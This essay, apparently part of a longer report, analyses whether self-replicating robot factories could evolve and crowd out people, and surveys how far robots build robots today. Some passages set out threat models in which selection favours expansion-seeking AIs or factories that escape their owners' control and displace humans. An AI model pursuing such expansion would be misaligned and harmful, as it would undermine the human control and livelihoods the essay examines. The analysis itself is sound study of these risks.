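No physical machine has yet evolved significantly by reproducing, but computer programs have. *More Recent Developments* describes Tierra, a system that the ecologist Tom Ray built in the early 1990s. Its programs competed for memory and processor time to copy themselves, sometimes with errors, and faster programs spread. Ray also saw small parasites appear that nobody had designed. They could not reproduce unaided, so they used their neighbours' code. An industrial equivalent might be a factory that stopped making its own bearings, took them from the factory next door and grew faster as a result. But in all such software worlds, novelty has so far tapered off after an early burst, while life on Earth has kept producing new forms for billions of years.

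In *The Next Evolution*, the last chapter of their history, Taylor and Dorin conclude that large physical evo-replicators are the type "least likely to be developed any time soon", because they would be very complex, cost a lot for little short-term benefit, and be dangerous. These are good reasons to doubt that anyone will deliberately build factories to evolve by chance, but weaker reasons to expect factories to stay the same, since the people or AIs in charge might keep changing them on purpose.

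### Why perfect copies could still evolve

Tierra evolved because Ray allowed copying errors. A factory's designers could guard against them by storing its plans as digital files and checking every copy. With a 256-bit checksum, a short number calculated from the whole file, the chance of missing a random error is about 1 in 10⁷⁷. Wear and accidents would still make factories differ, but a new factory built from the original plans would not inherit a cracked furnace, just as a child does not inherit a parent's broken leg. Small measurement errors could build up over generations if each factory set its gauges by those of its parent. Designers could prevent this by checking the gauges against a fixed physical reference, such as the wavelength of a laser.

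This is a strong objection to the idea that factories would evolve by accident, but selection can also act on deliberate changes. Hendrycks points out that later versions need only resemble earlier ones, whether their makers copy them exactly or redesign them. He gives the example of web browsers. Programmers changed them on purpose, users dropped Internet Explorer for Chrome, and Microsoft eventually built its next browser on the same technology as Chrome. Owners of robot factories would have a similar reason to copy whichever design grew fastest.

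Machines could also inherit changes in ways that animals cannot. Taylor and Dorin suggest that an engineer could alter a machine's plans to produce a particular change in its offspring, or that a parent could copy everything it had learned into the offspring's control system. An intelligent machine could even design a better successor. They knew of no serious scientific study of machines that redesign themselves, so nobody has evidence on how well this would work in a factory.

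An equation that Hendrycks mentions, the Price equation, separates the effects of selection and redesign. Let *z* be some trait of a factory, and *w* the number of factories that each existing one leaves after a year, counting itself. The average value of the trait then changes by

Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*, *z*)/*w̄* + E(*w*Δ*z*)/*w̄*

Bars mark averages. The covariance measures whether factories with more of the trait multiply faster. The other term measures how far new factories differ from the factories that built them, through errors or redesign. Perfect copying makes that term zero, but the covariance can still change the population.

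Suppose two factory designs start in equal numbers. A factory of either kind could double itself in a year by reinvesting all its output, but owners of the generous design send half the output to people, and owners of the lean design send only a tenth. A generous factory therefore becomes 1.5 factories in a year, and a lean one becomes 1.9. The average share going to people starts at 30% and falls to 27.6% after one year because the lean factories multiply faster. After ten years, lean factories outnumber generous ones by more than ten to one, and the share is down to 13%, even though every copy was perfect and no machine wanted anything.

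The example assumes that nobody intervenes. Farmers control which cattle breed, so they get cattle that suit them. If factory owners likewise chose designs for safety or usefulness, a fast-growing but harmful design would not spread. Hendrycks replies that competition would stop companies and armies from choosing freely. As evidence, he cites AI developers' move from chess programs with rules that people could inspect to neural networks that perform far better but whose reasoning is hard to follow. This shows that developers will give up some transparency for performance, but not that they would keep copying a factory design that was visibly harming them.

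Selection also requires competitors. If one government or one AI controlled every factory and used a single design, there would be no variants to select among. Hendrycks accepts that global coordination could prevent the process, but he thinks many competing AIs are more likely. Selection works faster when generations are shorter. He expects millions of generations of AI software within a human lifetime, but a factory that takes a year to copy itself would have only about 30 generations in 30 years. That is little time for blind evolution, although an engineer could improve the design in every generation. Selection would therefore probably reshape the software that runs the factories long before it changed the factories much.

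If several owners or AIs kept redesigning closed factories and copying the successful ones, the result would meet all three criteria. Calling it life would then be largely a matter of taste, since a definition could still require cells or descent from other organisms. Meeting the criteria would not settle whether the machines mattered morally. Hendrycks criticises leading AI scientists who welcome such machines as humanity's successors, arguing that evolution favours whatever spreads, whether or not it is good. Eliot's machines would meet the criteria without being conscious, so if they replaced humans, nobody would be left to benefit from their success.

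### How growth could crowd people out

One population can displace another simply by growing faster when both depend on the same limited resources. Bracken spreading across a pasture, for example, takes light, water and ground from the grass without attacking it. Taylor and Dorin warn that even very simple physical replicators could deprive our ecosystem of matter, energy and space if they multiplied fast enough, before they had evolved any intelligence. Factories would compete with people for flat land, fresh water, electricity and copper, and could put solar panels on land where wheat now grows.

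Energy allows a rough calculation of how soon the limits would matter. People use about 600 exajoules a year, which is an average of about 20 terawatts. The Earth intercepts sunlight over a disc with an area of 1.28 × 10¹⁴ square metres, at 1,361 watts per square metre, which makes about 174,000 terawatts. It reflects some 30% and absorbs the rest, about 120,000 terawatts. The ratio of absorbed sunlight to human use is therefore 6,000, and

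log₂(120,000 / 20) = 12.6 doublings.

A machine economy that started at today's level of energy use would thus pass the total during its thirteenth doubling. No industry could capture all that sunlight. About two-thirds of it reaches the surface, and land covers 29% of the planet, so panels with an efficiency of 20% on every square metre of land would provide about 4,600 terawatts. That is 230 times current use, or just under eight doublings. Here is how long each limit would take to reach at different speeds:

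| Doubling time | Panels on all land | All absorbed sunlight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 8 years | 13 years |
| 5 years | 39 years | 63 years |
| 35 years (growth of 2% a year) | 275 years | 439 years |

The one-year figure comes from estimates of an automated economy that reinvests everything it makes. Machines that began with a hundredth of today's energy use would need some extra time, because they would have to go through between six and seven more doublings.

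Humans reproduce far more slowly than these machines would. The world's population took 48 years to double from four billion to eight billion, and now grows by less than 1% a year. In the 13 years that machines would need to increase their energy use 6,000-fold, the human population would grow by about 12%. The United Nations expects the population to peak at around ten billion in the 2080s, so it may never double again.

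The last few doublings would take nearly all the space. Three doublings before panels covered all the land, they would cover an eighth of it, which people might barely notice if most of that were desert. If the area doubled every year, panels would cover a quarter of the land a year later and half the year after that. Farms occupy more than a third of the world's land, so the final doubling would have to take them. Laws to protect farmland would therefore have to be in place while most land still looked safe.

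Heat might become a problem sooner. Solar panels mostly redirect energy that the Earth would absorb anyway, but nuclear power stations add heat. If machines released 1,200 terawatts of nuclear heat, about six doublings above current energy use, they would add 1% to what the Earth absorbs from the Sun. That would warm the planet by roughly 0.7°C before counting feedbacks such as melting ice. Factories could probably tolerate much more warming than crops.

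These limits would also stop an economy run entirely by and for people, if it kept growing long enough. They do not imply that machines would take all the farmland. Growth might slow as easy sites ran out, or move into space, where Taylor and Dorin expect large self-replicating factories to be most useful. Owners might stop building once they had everything they wanted. But two countries in an arms race would have no such reason to stop, and neither would an AI whose goal was to expand.

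### What ownership and law could reserve for people

Laws already prevent some kinds of growth. A developer cannot put a warehouse in a national park, however profitable, and a farm's owner can refuse to sell. If such rules survived, a machine economy could grow to the edge of the protected land and stop there. MIT Technology Review's *human legacies when robots rule the earth* suggests that a world dominated by robots could develop gradually out of the human one, perhaps over centuries. Existing property rights would be more likely to survive a gradual change than a sudden one.

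In an article excerpted by Elon University, the writer Charles Platt asks Moravec who would buy anything once robots did all the work and nobody earned a wage. Moravec replies that governments would tax corporations and distribute the money, so people could retire at birth. The tax could be very low. If machines used 4,600 terawatts, 1% of that would be 46 terawatts, more than twice what humanity uses now.

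A low tax would also hardly slow the factories that paid it. Suppose an untaxed factory doubles each year, while one taxed at 1% of its output grows 1.99-fold. After 13 years, the untaxed industry would be only about 7% larger. If the tax were 50%, the untaxed industry would be about 42 times as large as the taxed one. Selection is therefore a serious danger only to arrangements that give people a large share of output, at least over a few decades. An AI or an owner who cared about people even slightly could provide for them without falling far behind competitors.

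Enforcing a tax is harder, because it takes an authority that can inspect factories and punish owners who refuse to pay. This would be difficult if the taxpayers were hundreds of times larger than the rest of the economy, and governments would probably rely on machines to do it. A country might also abolish its tax to attract factories, as countries already do with corporate taxes. Law can therefore reserve resources for people only as long as people, or machines that reliably act for them, control the means of enforcing it.

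Even if the law holds, ownership determines which people benefit. IZA World of Labor's *Who owns the robots rules the world* calls ownership the main factor in how robots affect most workers, and warns that workers without a stake could become serfs of the robots' owners. Its remedies include giving workers shares in their firms and taxing the owners of capital to redistribute the money. Without such measures, a few thousand families might own a vast machine economy while most people own nothing. Most people would then have to hope for charity, even though humanity as a whole had not been displaced.

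### Trade with machines that are better at everything

Economists have another reason to doubt that machines would leave people with nothing to do. Under the principle of comparative advantage, two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at every task. Suppose a robot can make 100 kilograms of steel or 50 meals in an hour, and a person can make 1 kilogram of steel or 2 meals. Each meal the robot cooks means 2 kilograms less steel, while each meal the person cooks means only half a kilogram less. If the person and the robot's owner trade one meal for one kilogram of steel, the person can cook for an hour and receive 2 kilograms of steel instead of making 1. The owner also gains, because the steel the robot makes in an hour can be traded for 100 meals, twice as many as the robot could cook in that time.

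This argument holds as long as robots' time is scarce, because a robot can't make steel during an hour it spends cooking. But self-reproducing factories could keep making robots, and nobody would pay a person more than it costs to have another robot do the same work. Binder's $30,000 robot, running without a break for five years, costs 68 cents an hour. If power, computing and repairs cost as much again, the total is about $1.36 an hour. A person working 2,000 hours a year at that rate would earn around $2,700. Competition between robot makers could push the wage even lower.

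Whether anyone could live on such a wage depends on prices. If machines made food and housing almost free, $2,700 might be enough to live comfortably. But growing food takes land, which the machines would also need. If a hectare could earn ten times as much from solar panels as from wheat, its owner would raise a farmer's rent to match, and bread would become expensive just as wages fell. People could therefore earn too little to survive, even though comparative advantage guarantees that some trade is worth making.

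Horses, which Butler also used as a comparison, are a grim precedent. The number of horses and mules in the United States fell from more than 20 million in the 1910s to about 3 million by 1960. Horses could still do some work after tractors arrived, but it was often worth less than the cost of feeding and stabling them, so farmers bred fewer. Unlike horses, people can own land and shares, vote, and refuse to accept the outcome. Those advantages protect them better than their labour would, but that protection depends on whether law and ownership would hold. Some human work would keep its value because customers may pay specifically for a human nurse, priest or footballer. That income depends on customers who have money, so it could supplement income from ownership but could hardly replace it.

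### Machines as human limbs

In 1865 the same newspaper published another reply, "Lucubratio Ebria", by Butler himself, who rejected the earlier letter's view without admitting that he had written it. He now argued that machines are additional human limbs, and that it was a mistake to treat them as separate creatures that might triumph over humanity. A spade extends the arm, a pocket-book extends the memory, and a train is a "seven-leagued foot" that five hundred people can own together. In his view, humans evolve partly by adding such limbs, and natural selection preserves the useful ones.

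On this view, a factory that builds factories is still part of a human economy, however little labour it needs. If its output grows a thousandfold, its owners become a thousand times more powerful, but no rival species has appeared. This describes industry well so far, because companies build machines to serve customers and scrap them when they stop being useful. But the view is not entirely reassuring, because Butler thought the rich were already more highly developed organisms than the poor, since they could attach many more machines to themselves as limbs, and the owner of a closed factory system would be an extreme case.

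Butler changed his mind again in *Erewhon*, where he described machines as parasites that exploit people's desire for material comfort. People work hard to make machines "breed better and better" because they profit from it, and the machines improve whether or not their makers end up better off. Moravec's forecast that business competition would automate all of industry relies on the same mechanism. The two scenarios can look identical for years, because in both people pay for the machines and the machines multiply.

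A closed factory, unlike its owner's hand, could keep running and copying itself after the owner lost control of it or died. In that respect it resembles a farmer's pig, which belongs to the farmer and lives on his feed but can find its own food and breed in the woods if it gets through the fence.

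## How much of robot production robots do today

Companies in Japan, China and the United States say that robots now build robots in their factories. At the most automated plants, machines do nearly all the routine work of making robot arms. Humanoid robots get most of the attention, but they mainly carry and sort parts for people or other machines. For robots to be made without human labor, machines would have to do every job in these factories and at their suppliers, including repairs. Most of what outsiders know about the plants comes from their owners, who like to present them as highly automated and rarely say how many hours people still work there.

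### Robot arms that make robot arms

FANUC, a Japanese maker of industrial robots, has run some production lines unattended since 2001. In Controls, Drives & Automation's *Leading by example* (2021), the head of its European business, Shinichi Tanzawa, said that more than 4,000 FANUC robots worked around the clock in the company's own factories. He said that the robots assembled new robots at one plant, and that some plants needed only a handful of people. Most of the staff, he said, were engineers, who received an alarm on their phones when something went wrong.

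The robots also help make the parts. FANUC's *Servo Motor Parts Machining Factory* describes a plant where robots work with lathes and grinding machines that cut shafts and flanges for motors. Machines there handle every step from material supply to shipping, including cleaning and inspection. Elsewhere, according to FANUC's *Introduction of Factories*, robots fit circuit boards and cooling fans into the amplifiers that drive the motors. FANUC also has plants for casting, pressing, sheet metal, moulds and paint, and it makes several kinds of machine tool. Few other manufacturers come as close to the stage of NASA's plan where a factory makes most of its own parts.

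FANUC clearly assembles robots fast enough to expand its own robot workforce quickly. The International Federation of Robotics, an industry association, reported around the time of Tanzawa's interview that FANUC made about 8,000 robots a month and had capacity for 11,000. Its factories therefore made as many robots every two weeks as worked in them, so FANUC could have doubled its robot workforce in that time by keeping its output instead of selling it. The new robots would have stood idle, though, because the machine tools, buildings and suppliers would not have doubled with them. FANUC lists no plant of its own for steel, bearings or chips, and it has long bought precision reducers, the gears at a robot's joints, from another Japanese company, Nabtesco.

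It is also unclear how long the lines can run alone. Industrial Automation India, a trade publication, says up to 30 days, while FANUC itself mentions only "long hours" of unmanned machining. The trade publication adds that people still do the preventive maintenance, programming and supervision. The 30-day figure measures how long the engineers can stay away, whereas a closed loop would have to run without them for decades.

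Older factory robots repeat a programmed motion and stop if something is out of place, but newer ones can sometimes recover. The manufacturer Yaskawa uses AI-equipped robots to assemble more AI-equipped robots at a factory in Kitakyushu, Japan, that reached full operation in July 2026. If a screw does not go in, the robot tries again. According to Fukuoka Now's *Yaskawa uses AI robots to build AI robots*, these retries raised the success rate from 99% to more than 99.9%.

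Raising the success rate per screw from 99% to 99.9% greatly reduces the number of robots people have to correct, because each robot contains many screws. Suppose a robot has 200 screws and each one succeeds or fails independently. At 99%, the chance that all 200 go in correctly is 0.99²⁰⁰, or 13%, so people would have to correct about 87% of robots. At 99.9%, the chance is 82%, and about 18% of robots would need correction. For 99 robots out of 100 to need no correction, the success rate would have to reach about 99.995%.

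### The humanoid factories of 2026

The robotics company 1X opened a plant in Hayward, California, in April 2026 to make a home robot called Neo. According to 1X's *NEO Factory* (2026), more than 200 people work there. Automatic lines wind copper coils, fit them into motors, solder connections and weld battery packs. 1X also makes the robot's hands, sensors and artificial tendons. Nvidia supplies the computer that runs each robot, and other suppliers make some of the remaining parts.

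1X's Neo robots stock parts for human technicians and do simple warehouse work, which the company describes under the heading "Robots Building Robots". The Los Angeles Times' *Robotics startup plans to build 10,000 home robots in California* (2026), which draws on a Bloomberg reporter's virtual tour, reports that the factory does not yet use Neos to build Neos. The company's founder, Bernt Børnich, calls that a long-term goal and says that for now "we need a lot of hands that know how to help build". TechRadar's *Ces robots humanoïdes commencent déjà à se fabriquer entre eux*, an article about the company's factory video, concludes that the robots essentially build one another, but the scenes it describes show robots carrying, sorting and collecting parts while many workers do the assembly.

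The plant's capacity is 10,000 robots a year, which is not the same as its output. By the end of April it had made 17,000 motors. Each of Neo's hands has 22 movable joints with a motor for every one, so the two hands alone need 44, and 17,000 motors are enough for fewer than 400 robots. If the present staff of 200 could reach full capacity, each robot would take about 40 hours of human work:

200 workers × 2,000 hours / 10,000 robots = 40 hours

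This leaves out everyone who works for the suppliers. 1X also has little financial reason to remove the last workers quickly, since 40 hours of labor at $30 an hour costs $1,200 and the robot sells for $20,000.

UBTECH, a Chinese robot maker, started production at a larger plant in Liuzhou on 12 September. Gasgoo's *One Unit Rolls Off Every 10 Minutes* (2026) gives its floor area as 14,000 square metres and its capacity as 10,000 humanoids a year. Headlines concentrated on the claim that it can finish one every ten minutes. The two figures fit together only if the line runs for a small part of the year:

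10,000 robots × 10 minutes = 100,000 minutes, or about 1,670 hours

That is roughly one eight-hour shift on 208 days. A line that kept that pace day and night would make more than 52,000 robots a year. UBTECH may be leaving room for growth, or may lack the parts or orders to make more, but its figures match a factory working ordinary hours and are not evidence that it runs unattended.

Global Times' *‘Robots building robots’* gives the most detailed account of the work, relying on UBTECH's own statement. The company's humanoids load, unload and stack materials. Driverless forklifts and carts move parts between sections, and software developed with Siemens schedules the work. Final assembly uses robot arms built to work next to people and "power-assist manipulators", which take the weight of a heavy part while a person guides it. This implies that people do at least some of the assembly. UBTECH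 has not disclosed what share of the work its robots do or how many people the plant employs. A company vice president said that mass-producing complex components would be extremely difficult without China's supply chain, so the plant also depends on outside factories.

XPeng, a Chinese maker of electric cars, launched a production line for its humanoid robot, IRON, on 8 September. The company says machines do more than 80% of the core manufacturing processes, according to Xinhua's *XPeng starts humanoid robot production line, targets mass production by year-end* (2026). At the launch, an IRON walked off the line on its own after automated final assembly. XPeng's claim is stronger than UBTECH's because it concerns assembly and includes a number. But XPeng does not say what counts as a core process, or whether the 80% refers to steps or hours. If assembly had 100 steps, and machines did 80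 of them in a minute each while people did the 20 hardest in 12 minutes each, machines would do 80% of the steps but people's work would take up 75% of the time.

XPeng's robots will not work on that line at first. The company plans to use them in its stores and business parks to greet customers, guide visitors, carry out inspections and handle small items. techAU's *XPENG's IRON humanoid walks off a new production line* points out that building one robot on a line does not prove that the line can build a thousand with few defects. XPeng aimed to start mass production by the end of 2026. Monika (2026) reports in *XPENG showcases eight IRON robots at Auto Guangzhou* that the company displayed eight IRONs at the Guangzhou motor show on 27 November, but the display gives little information about the line.

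Two American companies have similar plans. In 2025, Figure announced BotQ, a plant with an initial capacity of up to 12,000 humanoids a year, and said its own robots would help run the line. Tesla is further behind. Elon Musk told investors in January 2026 that its Optimus humanoids were not yet doing a significant amount of work in Tesla's factories. *China's Humanoid Robots Are Walking Off The Assembly Line On Their Own* (Richman, 2026) gives 2027 as Musk's target for the robot.

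In all these plants, purpose-built machines do far more of the manufacturing than humanoids. That fits Drexler's view that chains of simple machines suit mass production better than general-purpose robots. But people still design, install and repair the simple machines, and humanoids that deliver gears to technicians don't replace any of that work.

### What robots have achieved at work

The best-known trial of a humanoid robot in a factory took place at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. For ten months, Figure 02 took sheet-metal parts from a rack and placed them in a fixture, where conventional robots welded them together. According to BMW and the robot's maker, Figure, it worked ten-hour shifts, loaded more than 90,000 parts in about 1,250 hours and helped produce more than 30,000 cars.

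This comes to 72 parts an hour, or one every 50 seconds. Each car needed three of the parts, and Figure aimed to load all three within an 84-second cycle. At that speed, 30,000 cycles take 700 hours. For the other 550 hours or so, the robot was waiting for the line or working more slowly than planned. Figure also aimed for more than 99% correct placements and for shifts without human intervention, and it reported that the forearm failed most often. The trial shows that a humanoid can do one repetitive job in a real factory for months, but not that it was cheaper than a person or a fixed arm. The job is also much simpler than assembling a robot.

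BMW has continued with a different machine. *BMW Wants To Replace Factory Workers With Human-Shaped Robots* (King, 2026) describes a pilot in which a humanoid can use various tools attached to its hands to help produce batteries and other car components. Swapping tools avoids some of the difficulty of building a good hand, as Binder would expect.

Prices are another indication of how useful humanoids are. Digit robots made by Agility carry bins at a Schaeffler car-parts factory, where Agility's engineers map the building in advance and set up each task on site. Agility puts the cost of a robot at $10 to $25 an hour, and an entry-level job at the factory pays $20. A factory would therefore save at most half the hourly wage, and at the upper end of the range it would lose money unless the robot worked faster than a person. Binder's ideal robot costs only 68 cents an hour before power, computing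 and repairs. Agility's robots cost more partly because the company makes few of them and has to recover its development costs, and partly because real robots stop, need attention and do only some of a worker's tasks.

Robots do worse in unfamiliar places. In September 2026, Figure tested its newest control software in 30 homes that the robots had not seen before. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that the robots finished the whole task in 56% of trials, which involved tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds. A version trained without the company's data on human behaviour did so in 9%. The size of that gain supports Cotra's expectation that broad training will help robots as it helped language models. But no factory could use a worker that failed at nearly half its tasks, and Figure ran the test itself.

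A McKinsey consultant has estimated that only around 200 humanoids work in factories, but plans are much bigger. In October, Koetsier (2026), in *1,000 humanoid robots. 1 factory*, interviewed the president of Hexagon Robotics about what it would take to put 1,000 humanoids to work. Manufacturers make thousands of humanoids each year, so the small number working in factories suggests that most buyers want them for something other than factory labour.

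### How fast production could grow

In an Epoch AI study published in April 2026, Denain and Rivière also conclude that most humanoids go to researchers or serve as marketing. They estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025 and that output had been doubling every six months since 2022. (The Los Angeles Times gives 13,000 shipped, most of them by Chinese firms.) If this trend continued, the world would make around 75 million humanoids in 2031, but Denain and Rivière warn against extending it, because it starts from a tiny base and because of who the buyers are. Robotic arms do most of the robot-building today. Manufacturers made about 570,000 of them in 2025, and output had been doubling only about every eight years.

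The study estimates what would happen if humanoids suddenly became useful for most manual work. It looks at past surges in demand and works out which factories and components a new surge would require.

In one historical case, annual output of American fighter planes grew 1.25-fold a year before the Second World War and 2.8-fold a year during it. Synthetic rubber output went from almost no growth to growing 4.65-fold a year, although building the industry still took four years. In the cases most like robots, demand multiplied the yearly growth factor by 1.4 to 2.2. Denain and Rivière suppose that a similar surge in growth begins at the end of 2027, when humanoid output might have reached 200,000 a year. Three years of faster growth would bring it to between 10 and 30 million a year.

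Counting factories and components gives lower numbers. A new factory in China usually takes ten to twelve months to build, or six to nine at best. Tesla's Shanghai plant went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months. In most Western countries a new plant takes two years or more, although a company can convert an existing car plant in six to ten months.

Denain and Rivière use Agility's RoboFab plant to estimate how much factory space it takes to make humanoids. The plant has 70,000 square feet of floor and a target of 10,000 robots a year, which they cut by 40% because they suspect it is optimistic. That leaves about 0.09 robots per square foot per year, close to the figure for car plants. The estimate is reasonable, since the capacities announced by 1X and UBTECH work out at 0.17 and 0.07. At 0.09 robots per square foot, making 10 million humanoids a year would take some 110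 million square feet, or about 20 factories the size of Tesla's plant in Texas. Building the factories would take around 40,000 people, and running them would take between 40,000 and 120,000.

This workforce amounts to between 8 and 24 hours of factory labour per robot, compared with the 40 hours calculated for 1X. The figure again excludes the suppliers' labour, and the suppliers set the tighter limit.

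Denain and Rivière list the components of a fairly simple humanoid and divide the world's output of each by the number that one robot needs. Cameras, bearings, batteries and wiring are plentiful. Precision reducers are not. Manufacturers make about three million planetary reducers a year, and each humanoid uses six for its heaviest joints:

3,000,000 / 6 = 500,000 humanoids a year

Cycloidal reducers, another type, set the same limit of 500,000 humanoids a year, because two million are made and each robot uses four. Reaching that limit would require every existing customer to give up its supply, so the real limit today is lower. The next tightest limits come from torque sensors and precise position sensors, at 1.25 million humanoids a year, and one kind of screw drive, at 1.5 million. Very dexterous hands would make the shortage worse. Tesla's current design has about 50 actuators, or powered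 joints, in each hand, and the number of reducers per robot could triple if other companies copied it.

At the recent pace, humanoid production would double five more times in two and a half years and hit the reducer limit. But that limit can rise, because making reducers requires precision of a few thousandths of a millimetre but no clean rooms, and Chinese suppliers are expanding quickly. Denain and Rivière expect reducer output to double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030 even without a surge in demand, and think it could grow 10- to 30-fold with one. Robot makers can also change their designs to need fewer reducers. 1X, for instance, makes its own transmission, in which motors pull on tendons, and may not need some of the gears that others have to buy.

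Considering both factories and reducers, Denain and Rivière conclude that after a surge starting at the end of 2027, the world could clearly make 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. They consider 5 to 10 million plausible, and more than 15 million possible only if things went unusually well. These are estimates of what ordinary workers and managers could achieve. Denain and Rivière largely set aside robots that build more robots, because they think this would matter only after companies had put many capable robots to work. The study is therefore good evidence on how fast people could build up a robot workforce, but it offers little evidence on how fast that workforce could then multiply on its own.

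### From the mine to the machine shop

Robot factories use metal that people elsewhere mine, smelt and roll, though mining is already partly automated. In the Pilbara region of Western Australia, the mining company Rio Tinto runs driverless trucks, and since 2018 driverless trains have carried its iron ore to the coast. Staff monitor both from Perth, about 1,500 kilometres away. The company estimated that each driverless truck worked about 700 hours more in 2017 than a truck with a driver, at 15% lower cost. But people still load explosives into blast holes, operate most of the diggers, change tyres and do all the repairs. The company employs roughly 15,000 people in the region.

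Mining the iron ore for a robot takes very little human labour. Rio Tinto ships about 330 million tonnes a year from the Pilbara, which is 22,000 tonnes per employee, or 11 tonnes for each hour worked. A 60-kilogram robot made entirely of steel would need about 100 kilograms of ore, or about half a minute of a mine worker's time. Including contractors might double that time. Copper takes more work per kilogram because its ore usually contains less than 1% metal, but a robot needs only a few kilograms of copper.

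Steelmaking also takes little labour. American steelmakers used about ten hours of labour per ton in the early 1980s and now use less than two. Our steel robot would therefore contain about seven minutes of a steelworker's time. A Voestalpine rolling mill in Donawitz, Austria, makes up to 500,000 tonnes of steel wire a year with 14 operators, although a few hundred other people on the site do jobs such as transport. The remaining work is often infrequent and difficult. For example, a blast furnace needs a new lining of heat-resistant brick every 15 to 20 years, and hundreds of workers spend months cooling, stripping and rebuilding the furnace.

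Most of the human work in a robot comes late, in making components and assembling them. An owner who wants cheap robots should automate those stages first and has little reason to care about half a minute of work at the mine. But a closed loop has to eliminate that half-minute too, because it still requires somebody to be at the mine. Human labour at the mine is like the "vitamin parts" in NASA's study, which the factory has to import because it can't make them itself.

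FANUC's plants show how far the machining of parts can be automated, but they are exceptional. In an ordinary machine shop, a person sets up each new job, measures the first piece, replaces worn cutting tools and clears away tangled metal shavings. A robot can load the lathe, and sensors can detect a worn tool. This equipment pays for itself if the shop makes the same shaft a hundred thousand times. A closed loop would also need rare parts, such as a replacement gear for one old conveyor, and companies still find it cheaper to have a skilled machinist make them.

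### Power stations and repairs

Some power stations already run with nobody on site. Operators control many hydroelectric dams and solar farms remotely, and a large gas-fired station may have only a few dozen employees. A nuclear plant typically has between 500 and 800, and brings in hundreds more every 18 to 24 months to refuel the reactor and overhaul equipment. Delivering the electricity also requires crews to climb poles and replace transformers after storms. More than 100,000 people in the United States work installing and repairing power lines. A factory with its own solar panels and batteries would need far fewer line workers, which makes solar power the easiest choice for a closed loop, though people would still have to replace broken panels and inverters.

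Repair is the least automated work in nearly every stage. Software is now good at detecting when a bearing is about to fail, and FANUC's machines can send an alarm to an engineer's phone, but the engineer still has to come. About half a million people in the United States maintain and repair industrial machinery, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics expects their number to grow much faster than overall employment, partly because factories keep adding machines. Automation has so far shifted work from operators to mechanics, which is the opposite of what a closed loop requires.

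A self-replicating factory also has to construct each copy of itself, and none of the companies described here claims that its robots can build a factory. 1X says it set up its Hayward plant in three months, and it hired people to do it. Denain and Rivière's 40,000 builders would likewise have to pour the foundations, install the machine tools and adjust them until the parts came out right.

The table below shows where people are still needed at each stage other than chipmaking. It covers the most automated plants in each industry, so an average plant needs more people.

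| Stage | What machines do at the best sites | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Mining | Drive trucks and trains | Load explosives, operate most diggers, change tyres |
| Smelting and rolling | Control furnaces, roll and move metal | Deal with faults, reline furnaces |
| Machining common parts | Load, cut, clean, inspect and ship | Program new jobs, replace worn equipment |
| Reducers, bearings and sensors | Cut, grind and measure | Set up the processes, run and expand specialist plants |
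| Motors and batteries | Wind coils, solder, weld | Supervise lines, bring in materials, correct defects |
| Moving parts around a factory | Carry, stack and sort | Handle unusual items, set up routes and tasks |
| Assembling robot arms | Most routine assembly | Program, supervise, correct failures |
| Assembling humanoids | More than 80% of core processes at XPeng, by its own count | Most assembly at 1X; an undisclosed share at UBTECH |
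| Testing robots | Run long test cycles, scan surfaces | Judge fit and finish, repair robots that fail |
| Power supply | Run dams and solar farms by remote control | Refuel reactors, overhaul stations, repair lines |
| Repair | Detect faults, send alarms, retry simple steps | Nearly all physical repairs |
| Building the next factory | Lift, dig and weld under human control | Nearly everything else |

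## Whether machines could make their own chips

The table leaves out chipmaking, which many people expect to be the hardest part of the loop to close. A country can master most heavy industry and still fail at chipmaking. In EconoFact's *Are Semiconductors the New Oil* (2022), the historian Chris Miller points out that the Soviet Union built its own atomic weapons and put the first person into space, but never mastered computing. A closed loop would have to make the chips for its robots, machine tools, power stations and AI.

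### From quartz to finished chip

Ordinary quartz supplies the silicon for chips, but the crucibles that hold the molten silicon are made from much purer quartz, because impurities in them would spoil the melt. According to The Machine Behind AI, an unsigned online report, 70 to 90% of the quartz pure enough for chipmaking comes from two mines around Spruce Pine, North Carolina. Factories can also make very pure quartz synthetically, at a higher price, so a closed loop could run without those mines.

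Chemical plants purify the silicon until at most about one atom in a billion is an impurity. Wafer makers melt this polysilicon, pull a single large crystal from the melt and slice it into discs 30 centimetres across. A chip plant, or fab, then builds circuits on each disc in layers. For each layer it deposits a thin film, coats it with a light-sensitive chemical, projects a pattern onto it from a mask and etches away the unwanted material. Finally, packaging plants cut the wafer into chips, connect them to memory and seal them.

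| Step | Main suppliers | Specialist equipment |
|---|---|---|
| High-purity quartz | Two companies at Spruce Pine | Acid and chlorine purification plants |
| Chip-grade polysilicon | Mostly three firms, in Germany, the United States and Japan | Distillation columns, deposition reactors |
| Wafers | Five firms make over 80% | Crystal pullers, wire saws, polishing machines |
| Masks for the finest patterns | Two Japanese firms make most of the blanks | Electron-beam writers from two firms |
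| Lithography (projecting the pattern) | One firm for the finest patterns, three for older methods | Precision mirrors or lenses, lasers |
| Etching and deposition | Three firms sell most of the machines | Vacuum pumps, plasma sources, very pure gases |
| Packaging of AI chips | TSMC and a few others, with memory from three firms | Bonding machines, special insulating film |

Several chipmaking steps also require materials that a factory built mainly from iron and aluminium would not otherwise need to produce. The consultancy Deloitte lists silane, fluorinated gases, gallium, germanium and antimony among the possible bottlenecks.

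The finest chip patterns require extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that produce and focus it. In each machine, a laser hits 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second, turning each into a plasma that emits the light. Air and glass absorb EUV light, so the machine works in a vacuum and uses mirrors instead of lenses. The German firm Zeiss makes the mirrors, which must be smooth to within a fraction of a nanometre, and another German firm, Trumpf, makes the lasers. ASML has about 5,000 suppliers.

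Estimates of how many machines ASML makes differ. TBPN Digest's *Chips or energy* (2026) gives roughly 50 a year, at $350 million each. *Semiconductor Supply Chain Bottlenecks*, notes on an interview with the chip analyst Dylan Patel, gives about 70, rising to about 100 by 2030. ASML sold 44 in 2024 and has been expanding, so the lower estimate probably fits the recent past, while the higher one fits the near future. Prices range from a little over $200 million to nearly $400 million, depending on the model.

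*Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing*, by an engineer at one of Samsung's American fabs, estimates that a leading fab costs $10 to 25 billion and takes two to four years to build. TSMC's first fabs in Arizona fit those ranges. The company budgeted $65 billion for three, and the first took about three and a half years from the start of construction to volume production.

### What people still do in a fab

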